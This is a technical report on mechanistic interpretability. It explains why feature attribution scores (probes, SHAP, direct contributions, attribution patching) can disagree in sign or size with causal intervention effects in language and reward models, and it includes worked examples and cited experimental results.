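# When attribution rankings and causal intervention effects disagree in sign or size

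## What attribution scores and interventions measure

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers examine the numbers inside the network as well as its outputs, often to find which internal parts matter for a given output. For example, they might look for the parts of a language model that lead it to complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

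Researchers can assess how much a part of a network contributes to its output in two ways. They can compute an attribution score, which estimates the contribution without disturbing the network. Or they can intervene, which means changing the part, running the rest of the network again and measuring how far the output moves. Scores take less compute, because a single pass through the network can score every part, while each intervention needs its own run. Researchers therefore often rank the parts by score and intervene only on those near the top, which makes sense as long as the scores predict the interventions' effects.

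Often they don't. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from Gemma-2-9B, a language model made by Google. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method had selected 39 internal features as relevant to the task. Removing the feature it ranked first barely changed the probability. Removing the feature it ranked 23rd changed it to 0.403, and the change was upwards: the model became more confident in the right answer after losing a supposedly relevant part. (They chose this example after the fact, as an illustration.)

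### Features and the tools for finding them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At every layer and token position, the model's state is a long list of numbers called activations. Single entries in that list, called neurons, are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units inside the model whose activity they can read and change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses a stricter definition, which requires that a feature's activity both predict a concept and causally affect how the model expresses it. The looser definition is more useful for comparing attribution scores with interventions because it doesn't assume the causal effect that is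 in doubt.

The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few active features out of many thousands. Its encoder takes the activations h and computes an activity z for each feature. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction d by that activity and adds up the results:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity, so that nearly all the z's are zero on any one input. Some error always remains, and every intervention in Guo and colleagues' experiments leaves it in place and edits only the feature under study.

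An SAE describes only the model's state at one point, so researchers use transcoders to describe the computation that leads from one state to the next. Each layer of a standard language model contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which applies the same nonlinear function at each position separately. A transcoder is a sparse network trained to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, as a sum of a few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can add to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later layers. Attribution graphs, which are usually built from transcoder features, map how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the model's output.

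### The residual stream and the logits

The layers communicate through a running total called the residual stream. Each layer takes the current total and adds its own output to it:

h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + attention output + MLP output

After the last block, the residual stream is thus the sum of the original token representation and everything the blocks have added. The model rescales this vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, which gives one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

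This additive structure makes attribution look easy. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows that the logits are a linear function of the layers' outputs if the rescaling factor is held fixed. Each block's addition to the residual stream then contributes separately to every logit.

Researchers often summarise the output by a logit difference, the gap between the logits of two candidate answers. For the standard test sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk ...", it is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A part of the model that favours names in general raises both logits and leaves the difference unchanged, so the measure isolates the choice between the two names. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure most when measures conflict. Probabilities are less dependable,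 because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. However, the logit difference can rise either because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's logit fell, and a crude change that damages the whole model may lower the wrong answer's logit.

### Attribution scores

An attribution score estimates a feature's contribution to an output without changing the feature. The score may be, for example, the feature's direct addition to a logit, or a coefficient from a regression of the output on the feature's activity. In attribution patching, it is the gradient (the rate at which the output responds to a small change in the feature) multiplied by the change the researcher is considering.

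Guo and colleagues give the gradient version an exact form. Let H be the activations, F(H) the output, and Δ the edit that an intervention makes. Then

attribution = average over prompts of Δ · ∇F(H)

finite effect = average over prompts of F(H + Δ) − F(H)

The attribution is the first-order effect of the edit, or how much the output would change if it kept changing at its initial rate. Both lines contain a particular output F and a particular intervention Δ, so a score measures a feature's importance only for that output and that intervention.

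### Intervention effects

An intervention effect is the measured change in the output when a researcher sets a feature to another value and runs the rest of the model again. Barez and colleagues write it as a subtraction, where M is the chosen measure of output:

effect = M(original run) − M(changed run)

*Ablation* replaces the feature's activity with zero, an average, or a value from another input. For an SAE feature with activity z and direction d, zero ablation subtracts zd from the activations. Mean ablation adds (r − z)d, where r is the feature's average activity. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled for activations in general, since an activation of zero has no special meaning. For sparse features, however, zero does roughly mean "absent", because they are inactive on most inputs.

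*Activation patching* replaces an activation with its value from a contrasting prompt. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one activation with its saved value. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that activation carried information about the landmark. The contrasting prompt determines what the experiment can find. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate the parts of the model that track the prompt's language, but might miss the parts that recall where the Colosseum is.

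*Steering* adds a chosen multiple α of a feature's direction d to the activations h, giving h + αd. A positive α amplifies the feature. Steering also works on a feature that is inactive on the prompt, where zero ablation would change nothing.

Sign conventions differ between papers, so this report uses one from here on. A positive score predicts that ablation lowers the output and amplification raises it, and a negative score predicts the reverse. With the subtraction above, a positive ablation effect means that the output fell, so an accurate score has the same sign as its ablation effect. McGrath and colleagues subtract in the other order, so they report a fall as a negative number. Guo and colleagues' attribution is also a predicted change, and is negative when the edit removes a helpful feature.

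Directions also have signs. Researchers often match a feature to a known concept by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two directions line up, and drop the sign of the result. A direction and its exact opposite then count as equally good matches, although steering along one undoes steering along the other. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) documents a class of sign-handling bugs in such tests and presents an auditing tool whose interface prevents them.

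### Direct, indirect and total effect

Changing a feature has consequences of two sorts. Its own addition to the output changes, and so does the behaviour of every later component that takes it as input. McGrath and colleagues borrow definitions from the theory of causal inference to separate the two. Let Y be the output on a given prompt, Z the component under study, z its normal value, z′ the replacement, and M the components that come after it. With the subtraction arranged to fit the convention above:

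total effect = Y(original) − Y(Z set to z′, M free to respond)

direct effect = Y(original) − Y(Z set to z′, M held at original values)

indirect effect = Y(original) − Y(Z kept at z, M set to the values that go with z′)

An ordinary ablation measures a component's total effect, while the component's own addition to a logit closely approximates its direct effect. In a language model, only components at the final token position can directly affect the next-token logits, because the output of components at earlier positions can reach those logits only through attention.

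The two quantities can differ greatly even in a simple system. McGrath and colleagues describe an output that is the sum of a component x and a later component that always equals −x. If x is 3, the later component is −3 and the output is 0. Setting x to zero while holding the later component at −3 lowers the output to −3, so the direct effect of x is 3. If the later component is allowed to respond, it also goes to zero, so the output stays at 0 and the total effect is 0. The indirect effect is −3, because keeping x at 3 while the later component goes to zero raises the output from 0 to 3. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here, as they do in any linear system, but they may not in a nonlinear one.

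### A linear case in which everything agrees

Take a model with three features, whose output is

y = 2a + b − 0.5c

and an input on which a = 1, b = 1 and c = 2. The output is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. Each feature's contribution is its weight times its activity, and zeroing the features one at a time gives the following.

| Feature | Activity | Weight | Contribution | y after zeroing | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
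| a | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| c | 2 | −0.5 | −1 | 3 | +1 |

Removing a feature changes y by the negative of its contribution, and doubling its activity changes y by the contribution itself. The effects of removing several features add up, so removing a and b together lowers y by 3. A gradient-based score gives the same numbers because the gradient in a linear model is the weight. The contributions alone are therefore enough to predict the results of all these experiments.

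The agreement depends on several assumptions, and small alterations to the example break it.

One is linearity. Suppose that y is capped at 1. The underlying sum is still 2, so a tiny change to any feature has no effect on y and all the gradients are zero, but removing a still takes y from 1 to 0. Linearity is not enough if the score comes from correlations instead of the model's weights. Guo and colleagues split the gap between a regression-based prediction and an intervention's first-order effect into three terms. The term that reflects curvature is zero when the output is linear in the activations, but another term can remain when the feature is correlated with things that the intervention doesn't change.

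The example also assumes that later parts of the model do not change in response to an intervention. Suppose instead that the model computes b from a by the rule b = 2 − a. The original run is the same, but zeroing a now raises b to 2, so y falls only to 1. The direct effect of a is still 2, but its total effect is now only 1.

Finally, the score and the experiment must concern the same output and the same change. A feature that adds 1 to both the "Mary" and "John" logits should score 1 for the "Mary" logit and 0 for the logit difference. The type of change also matters. Adding one unit to each feature in the table moves y by 2, 1 and −0.5, so b has a larger effect than c under this change, although their ablation effects were equal in size. If c equals 2 on every input, mean ablation replaces 2 with 2 and has no effect.

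### Wrong size, wrong order, wrong sign

A score and an intervention can disagree in size, order or sign. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) drew similar distinctions from interviews with 25 data scientists who used methods for scoring a model's inputs. Of these, 21 counted a different set of top features as a disagreement, 18 a different ordering among them, and 19 a different direction of contribution. Almost none cared about the raw values, which 24 thought were not comparable across methods. The data scientists' problem was harder in one respect, because they were comparing explanations with no way of telling which was right, whereas an intervention effect measures what the model does under a stated change.

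A score has the wrong size if, for example, it predicts a fall of 2 and ablation produces a fall of 0.3. The average absolute gap between score and effect, which Barez and colleagues call effect-size error, is the natural summary of these errors, but it makes sense only if the two are on the same scale. Errors of size can be harmless because scores that are all ten times too large still rank the features correctly.

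For order, the usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces each list of numbers by ranks and asks how well the ranks match, from 1 for identical order, through about 0 for no relation, to −1 for exact reversal. For n features without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1))

If the scores rank five features 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the ablation effects rank them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared rank differences sum to 4 and Spearman's ρ is 0.8. Spearman's ρ can compare many features on the same prompt or, as Barez and colleagues propose, follow one feature or component across many prompts. A high value on one of these measures does not imply a high value on the other.

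Sign agreement is the share of features whose predicted and measured effects have the same sign. Its value depends on which features are included and what counts as a disagreement. Krishna and colleagues divide by the length of the top-ranked list, so a feature that appears in only one of the two lists counts as a failure. Guo and colleagues include only ablations with a nonzero measured effect and count a prediction of zero as a disagreement. Guessing signs at random would score about 50% on Guo and colleagues' version, but a method that often predicts zero can score well below that even if its nonzero predictions don't systematically have the wrong sign.

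Attribution scores can rank features in the same order as their ablation effects and still get a sign wrong. Suppose that three features have scores of 2, 1 and −1, and that ablating them gives effects of 2, 1 and 0.5. The rank correlation ρ is 1 even though the third score has the wrong sign, because ranks don't record whether a value is positive or negative. Ranking by absolute value, which Krishna and colleagues note is how people typically select the top features, makes this problem worse. In the linear example, b and c tie for second place when ranked this way, although removing b lowers the output and removing c raises it. Ablating all the top features to weaken a behaviour may therefore strengthen it.

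## Scores based on activations, probes and direct contributions

Researchers usually find features by collecting prompts that show some behaviour, recording which features are active, and ranking them by how closely their activity tracks the behaviour. This ranking is observational because it is made without changing anything inside the model. Much of the reported disagreement between rankings and interventions arises because the score measures something other than the effect of changing the feature, not because it approximates that effect poorly.

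The simplest scores use activity alone, such as the correlation between a feature's activity and the model's output, or the difference in its average activity between two groups of prompts. Others come from a probe, a small separate model trained to predict a label or an output from the activations. Direct contributions to the output use the model's own weights, but they leave out a component's effects through later layers.

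### What observation leaves open

Suppose that two features, a and b, always have the same activity. A model might compute its output as y = 2a, y = 2b or y = 3b − a. These rules give the same output whenever a equals b, so no amount of recorded activity can distinguish them. But if both features are at 1, ablating a by setting it to zero lowers y by 2 under the first rule, leaves y unchanged under the second, and raises y by 1 under the third.

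Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let F be the output as a function of the activations, x₁ one of the recorded activations, and V the set of directions that one can build from differences between recorded activations. Take any vector ζ perpendicular to V and define a second function:

F*(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

The extra term is zero at every recorded activation, so F and F* fit the records equally well. But if an intervention changes the activations by ū on average, its effect under F* differs from its effect under F by ū · ζ. If any part of ū lies outside V, ζ can be chosen to give the effect under F* any value. Correlations, rank tests and probe coefficients are the same for every choice of ζ, so without further assumptions about F they can't determine the effect's size or sign.

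The condition is easy to meet because n prompts span at most n − 1 directions, while the activations in these experiments have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions at every token position. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length, and no group had more than eleven prompts. In the median case, over 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside the recorded directions. That figure is specific to their design, since a larger sample would cover more directions. The proof also applies only to someone working from recorded data alone. Anyone with the model's weights can compute the first-order effect from the gradient.

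### Three ways a probe can go wrong

A linear probe fits a line to the output as a function of some reading of the activations, such as their projection onto a feature's direction. Its slope β can be turned into a forecast: multiply β by the average change that the intervention makes to the reading. Guo and colleagues call the result the probe-implied change, ρ. They then split its distance from the intervention's first-order effect, α, into three terms that add up exactly:

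ρ − α = s + c − e

Four more symbols define the terms. Let Δ be the edit on one prompt and ū its average, γ the average gradient, b the least-squares slope of the output on all the activations, and v the change in all the activations that normally accompanies the edit's change in the probe's reading. Then

s = v · (b − γ)

c = (v − ū) · γ

e = average of (Δ − ū) · (∇F − γ)

The first term, s, called the Stein residual, is the gap between a slope fitted across prompts and the model's average local slope. The omitted-variable term, c, appears when the reading normally varies with things that the intervention does not change. The covariance term, e, appears when the edit is larger on prompts where the model is more sensitive to it. This can happen with ablation, which removes whatever activity is present, but not with steering, which adds the same amount on every prompt.

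Guo and colleagues give a small example of each. The last column, calculated from their set-ups, adds the average effect of the full change.

| Activations | Output | Change made | Probe predicts | First-order effect | Full effect | Term responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | add 1 to x | 1 | 3 | 4 | s |
| x₁ and x₂ always equal | x₂ | add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | c |
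| x is 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | e |

In the first row, the line through the two points has slope 1, although the curve has slope 3 at both of them. In the second, the probe reads x₁ and attributes to it an effect that x₂ produces. In the third, the probe predicts the effect of the ablation correctly, while the gradient overestimates it by a factor of two. A gap between a probe and the first-order effect, which is what the decomposition measures, therefore doesn't show that the probe is wrong about ablation, because the first-order effect is only an estimate of what a large change does.

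In language models, the omitted-variable term is often due to token position. A probe that reads only the final token can't detect a feature that is active only on earlier tokens, so it predicts that removing the feature will have no effect, however much the model depends on it.

### How far off the scores are in four language models

Guo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. Their eleven tasks ranged from naming capitals to two-digit subtraction. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to measure effects, with the log-probability of the correct answer as the output.

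The "Turkish" example, in which removing the 23rd-ranked feature mattered far more than removing the first, comes from these experiments. The features were ranked by FDFI, a statistical measure of feature importance that allows for dependence between features. Removing the first feature changed the activations four times as much as removing the 23rd, but hardly changed the answer. The gradient predicted both effects closely. In standardised units of log-probability, it predicted a rise of 0.012 for the first feature and 0.224 for the 23rd, and the measured rises were 0.015 and 0.201. FDFI's statistic has no sign, so the ranking was wrong only about order and did not imply that removing a feature would make the right answer less likely.

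Probe slopes imply both a size and a direction for the effect of steering, but the sizes were far off. For the features that FDFI selected, the first-order effect of steering was a median of 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe slope, depending on the model. The researchers also picked the ten features per task with the largest slopes and steered along each by a small amount. The slopes were typically 130 to 400 times the measured effects, and they had the wrong sign for half of these features in GPT-2 and a fifth in Gemma-2-9B. The gradient had the right sign in all 380 cases, as it should for a small enough step.

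Ablating single features is a harder test because it changes each feature by its full activation. The table gives the share of ablations for which each method predicted the direction of the effect, excluding ablations that had no effect.

| Model | Gradient | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe's figures look worse than chance mostly because predictions of zero count as misses and the probe uses only the final token. Of the 548 feature-task pairs where the gradient predicted a non-negligible ablation effect, 213 involved a feature that never fired at that token. A fairer comparison includes only pairs where the probe slope and the gradient's estimate for steering both differ reliably from zero. Their signs were opposite in 27 of 141 such pairs among FDFI's selections, and in 22 of 80 among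 the features with the largest slopes. This error rate of roughly a fifth to a quarter is far below 80%, but still serious for anyone planning an intervention.

Guo and colleagues also tried probes that read every position, using averages over the whole prompt. This removed nearly all the zero predictions, but the signs still differed from the gradient's in 16% to 54% of cases. Some unknown part of those differences is sampling noise.

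These errors change which features a researcher would pick. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues steered along each feature that FDFI had selected, with steps equal to that feature's largest observed activity. The gradient-based score ranked the feature with the largest response first in 16 combinations. FDFI's own statistic did so in 3 and the probe slope in 1, while random choice would average 3.3. They then ablated sets of up to ten features on fresh prompts. Sets chosen by gradient had larger average effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank test or probe slope in all 28 combinations. They also had larger effects than FDFI's sets in 23, but that difference could be due to chance after allowing for variation between tasks. The comparison gave the gradient-based sets some advantage, because only they were designed to maximise this effect. A large effect also isn't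 necessarily useful, as the rise in "Turkish" shows.

### Scores that explain a probe instead of the model

Several popular attribution methods start from a function f, a set of inputs x and a baseline b, and divide the difference between f(x) and f(b) among the inputs. SHAP averages the change that each input makes over the possible orders in which one could bring the inputs in. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from baseline to input, and gradient × input uses the gradient at the input only:

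Integrated Gradients = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × average of ∂f/∂xⱼ along the line

gradient × input = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∂f/∂xⱼ at x

Gradient × input need not divide the difference exactly. The scores depend on what f is. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) took f to be a probe. They ran film reviews through GPT-2 Small, recorded the activations of SAE features at layer 7, and trained two probes to tell positive reviews from negative ones. One probe was linear, and the other was a small neural network that took 116 of the features as input. They scored the features by their contribution to the probe. Then they steered along each of the 116 features in GPT-2 itself and measured the logit for "wonderful" minus the logit for "awful".

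The scores matched one another much better than they matched the measured effects. With the neural probe, the rank correlation was 0.80 between Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, 0.62 between Integrated Gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 between SHAP and gradient × input. With the linear probe, the three methods are algebraically identical, so their perfect agreement is uninformative. In the table, "order" is the rank correlation between absolute scores and absolute effects, and "direction" is the rank correlation between signed scores and signed effects.

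| Probe | Score | Order | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP and both gradient methods | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Neural | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Neural | Integrated Gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Neural | Gradient × input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

SHAP carried some information about which features had large effects but none about the direction of those effects. The plain weights of the linear probe carried some information about direction but none about size. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that order and direction need separate tests, since a researcher who tested only order would have preferred SHAP and one who tested only direction would have rejected it. The evidence for any of these correlations is weak. On the full set of 116 features, the largest ones stayed significant after correction for the number of tests. When the researchers repeated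 the experiment on ten random draws of 20 features, none of the 150 results did, though samples of 20 can detect only strong correlations.

The match was poor because SHAP explained the probe, while the steering experiment measured GPT-2. A feature can help a probe recognise a positive review even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to choose between "wonderful" and "awful". SHAP could therefore describe the probe perfectly and still fail this test. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design deliberately, because researchers who train a probe usually want to learn about the model underneath. Their result is evidence against drawing conclusions about the model from an explanation of the probe. It has little bearing on SHAP or Integrated Gradients when f is the model's own output.

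The near-zero figures for direction may have a still simpler cause. For the linear probe, a feature's overall score works out as

score = weight × (average activity in 2,000 scored reviews − average activity in 100 background reviews)

Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference in brackets is close to zero and its sign depends largely on which reviews were drawn. Multiplying a weight by a number whose sign is nearly random destroys the information about direction. Some information about size remains, because features with large weights and variable activity still tend to get large scores. The table shows both effects.

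Scoring each review separately avoids the problem, since a feature's activity in one review can differ a lot from the average. Xie and Al-Moubayed did this for 100 sentences, using ablation and looking only at features that were active in the sentence. The separate scores had small positive correlations with the direction of the effects (0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural one), while the averaged scores had negative correlations (−0.311 and −0.438). The averaged scores predicted the order of the effects at least as well as the separate scores, and clearly better with the neural probe (0.371 against 0.077). Without the restriction to active features, the separate scores predict order better than the averages. That advantage comes from identifying which features are active, since ablating an inactive feature does nothing.

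Xie and Al-Moubayed also built cases with a known answer, by adding a short clause such as "it was" plus a sentiment word to a neutral sentence, or by deleting the only sentiment word from a sentence. A good score should rank the features whose activity changed above randomly chosen ones. SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time after an insertion, but only 52% of the time after a deletion. That is hardly better than chance, although GPT-2's output moved the expected way in 77% of deletions. A score of this kind is therefore better at finding what is present in a text than what has been removed. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest this is because a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

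### Direct contributions and total effects in reward models

A probe is a stand-in for the model, but researchers can also read contributions off the model's own weights. This is particularly easy in a reward model, a network that rates an answer with a single number. Developers use such ratings to train language models towards answers that people prefer. Like a logit, the reward splits into one term for each block if the final normalisation is held fixed. With w for the weights of the last step and β₀ for a constant,

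reward = w · (token representation) + sum of w · (each attention or MLP output) + β₀

In *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, Nadaf (2026) compared these direct contributions with activation patching on two public reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Each model has 64 blocks, one attention and one MLP block in each of 32 layers. For a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, Nadaf took one block at a time, replaced its output throughout the preferred answer with its output for the rejected one, and measured the change in reward. The table gives the rank correlation between the absolute contributions and the absolute patching effects.

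| Type of preference | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the Skywork helpfulness example, the two rankings share none of their top three components. The largest contributions came from the last three MLPs (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 units of reward), but patching the late MLPs had almost no effect. The largest patching effects came from the first MLP (30.31), the second MLP (11.53) and the first attention block (6.09).

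Each figure in the table comes from a single pair of answers. Having 64 blocks makes a correlation look precise, but a different pair might give a different one. The contributions themselves are stable across pairs. The last MLP was among the top ten contributors in at least 192 of the 200 pairs of each type. Nobody knows yet whether the patching results are equally stable, because a full pass over one pair takes about half an hour. Nadaf correlated absolute values, so the correlations don't measure whether the signs agree.

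A block's term in the sum is close to its direct effect, while patching measures its total effect. These should differ for an early block. The first MLP's output feeds into every later layer at every token, but its term in the sum covers only what it adds at the final token and passes directly to the output. A low contribution combined with a large patching effect is therefore normal for early layers, even in a model with no redundancy.

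The last MLP's small effect is more likely to come from a similar contribution to both answers than from the parallel paths that Nadaf says compensate for changes to late MLPs. Only the normalisation and the final weights come after the last MLP, so no later component can compensate. If a block adds 5.6 to the reward of both answers, it adds nothing to the gap between them, and swapping its outputs changes nothing. In that case, for late blocks as well, the score measured the contribution to one answer's reward, while the experiment measured the difference between the contributions to the two answers.

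The patching effects may also be misleading. In Skywork's helpfulness pairs, the two answers differed in reward by 6.4 units on average, so replacing the whole answer would typically move the reward by about 6. Yet replacing only the first MLP's output moved it by 30. This pair may have had an unusually wide gap, but it seems more likely that combining early-layer activations from one answer with the first MLP's output from the other put the model into a state that no real text produces.

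Nadaf's practical advice to explore with contributions and patch before making a causal claim still holds. But the results don't support the stronger conclusion that attribution in general fails to predict causal importance in reward models. Testing that would require comparing like with like, for instance each patching effect with a gradient estimate of the same replacement.

### Features that detect a concept and features that produce it

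People who steer models with SAE features usually choose them by looking at the text that activates them. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested whether this picks features that work. For each feature they listed the 20 tokens that its direction favours most when multiplied by the model's output matrix. The feature's input score is the share of the tokens that activate it most strongly that also appear on this list. Its output score comes from amplifying the feature on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and checking how far the best-ranked token on the list rises:

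P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

output score = P with the feature amplified − P without

They computed both scores for 100 features in each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features rarely scored high on both. Those in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to have input scores near zero and high output scores. One feature at layer 8 of the smaller model fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82. Steering with it produced ordinary text at moderate strength and "school school school" at high strength, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 had an input score of 0, but steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair.

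Discarding features with low output scores helped a good deal. Arad and colleagues counted how many of the 20 listed tokens turned up in each steered continuation. The average rose from around 0.5 or 0.6 with all features to between 1.1 and 1.4 with only the highest-scoring ones, while discarding the same number at random made no difference. The output score and this measure of success share a list of tokens, which favours the score. A separate benchmark, AxBench, avoids this by rating whether the text expresses the intended concept, reads fluently and follows instructions. There the average score on Gemma-2-9B rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. (The paper's claim of a two- to threefold improvement compares these results with earlier published ones. Against its own unfiltered runs, the gains are about 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold.)

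The output score's success shows that an intervention on one prompt, which takes little compute, can predict how a feature behaves in longer steering experiments. This is not evidence for observational scores, because the output score is itself measured by intervening. The input score needs no intervention. It describes quite well what a feature responds to but predicts poorly what the feature does.

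Activity can still help identify features that affect a model's output, however. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used it to find features involved in operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a made-up rule. They used three kinds of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and kept the features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples and consistently so across different versions of the prompt. This left 4 to 78 features per task, out of about 65,000. They then ablated each set together on prompts that the model normally got right. In one SAE, removing nine selected features cut accuracy on a labelling task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Ablating the selected features reduced accuracy more than ablating the matched controls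 in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, although in the weakest case accuracy fell only to 95.7%, against 98.3% for the controls.

So a purely observational rule can find a group of features that the model needs. Predicting what each feature does to the output is another matter. Hoang and colleagues removed single features in many contexts and recorded the resulting change in all the logits, Δ. If a feature always has the same kind of effect, the changes should point the same way, which one can check by averaging their cosine similarity over every pair of contexts i and k:

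C = average of cos(Δᵢ, Δₖ)

A value near 1 means that removing the feature moves the logits in one consistent direction. Few features had values near 1. Removing a feature always subtracts a multiple of the same vector from the activations, but later layers transform that change differently depending on the rest of the prompt. The effects were more orderly for features linked to facts, such as which country a city is in, though they usually spread over several directions. They were mostly diffuse for features linked to copying and rule-following.

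Removing a feature that helps the model copy should lower the logit of whichever word the model was about to copy, which differs from prompt to prompt. A score for the feature's influence on any fixed word, averaged over many prompts, could therefore be close to zero even if the model relied on the feature on every prompt.

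## Errors from the linear approximation

Gradient-based scores avoid most of the problems with probes and direct contributions because they estimate how a specified change affects the model's own output. They are still approximations, calculated as if the output kept changing at its initial rate. This is usually accurate enough to give the right sign for single SAE features, as in Guo and colleagues' ablations, but it can be badly wrong for larger components and larger changes.

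### The estimate and its error

Let a be a component's activation, a + δ its value on a contrasting prompt, and M the chosen measure of output. Activation patching measures

exact effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Measuring this for every component can be impractical, because there are so many. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons across the token positions of one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a language model made by DeepMind. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes, which record the activations on the two prompts, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients:

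estimate = δ · ∇M(a)

Both quantities are changes in the output, so a fall is negative here. Taylor's theorem shows what the estimate leaves out:

exact effect = δ · ∇M(a) + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M, and δᵀHδ measures how fast the slope changes in the direction of the patch. The remainder contains the effects of third and higher derivatives.

If the output is M(a) = a − 1.5a² and a patch moves a from 0 to 1, the linear estimate of the effect is +1, because the gradient at 0 is 1. The exact effect is M(1) − M(0) = −0.5, so the estimate has the wrong sign. The second derivative is −3 everywhere, so the second-order term is ½ × (−3) × 1² = −1.5. Adding it to the estimate gives exactly −0.5, since a quadratic has no higher-order terms.

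The linear estimate would have had the right sign if the patch had stopped short of a = 2/3, because the output rises until a = 1/3 and returns to zero only at a = 2/3. Doubling a patch doubles the estimate but quadruples the second-order term, so the relative error tends to grow with the size of the change.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, turn the ratio of the two terms into a reliability score:

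R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |estimate|)

The estimate is less reliable when R is high. In the example, R is 3/2 = 1.5. For a quadratic output, the exact effect is the estimate multiplied by 1 − R when the curvature works against the gradient, and by 1 + R when it works with the gradient. The estimate therefore has the wrong sign only when R is above 1 and the curvature works against the gradient. When R is high and the curvature works with the gradient, the estimate has the right sign but is too small.

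### Flat regions and cancelling paths

The estimate is also too small when the starting point lies in a flat region of the model's response. Researchers call this saturation, and in language models it usually comes from attention. An attention block runs several heads in parallel. At each token position, a head compares a query vector with the key vector of each available position to score that position. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the positions' value vectors.

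Suppose a head attends to two positions, and the attention score for the first is higher by 8. The first position's weight is then 0.9997. A patch that makes the scores equal lowers the weight to 0.5, a change of about −0.5. But the softmax is almost flat at the starting point, with a slope of 0.000335, so attribution patching predicts a change of −8 × 0.000335, or about −0.003. A feature that controls where the head attends could therefore have a large effect but an attribution score near zero.

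Scores can also be near zero because a component affects the output along several paths whose effects nearly cancel. A modest error on one path can then cause a large relative error in the total, or reverse its sign. For example, if the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the true total is +1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% gives a total of +0.1, and overestimating it by 20% gives −0.8.

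Kramár and colleagues designed AtP\*, a modified form of attribution patching, to reduce both problems. For a patched query or key, it recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. In the example above, this would give the correct change in attention weight, −0.5. Doing this for all queries and keys adds less computation than two forward passes.

AtP\* handles cancellation with a procedure called GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, so paths that cancel in the full calculation don't cancel in every repeat. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates. This finds components that plain attribution patching misses, but it discards the sign, so the score doesn't show whether a component raises or lowers the output.

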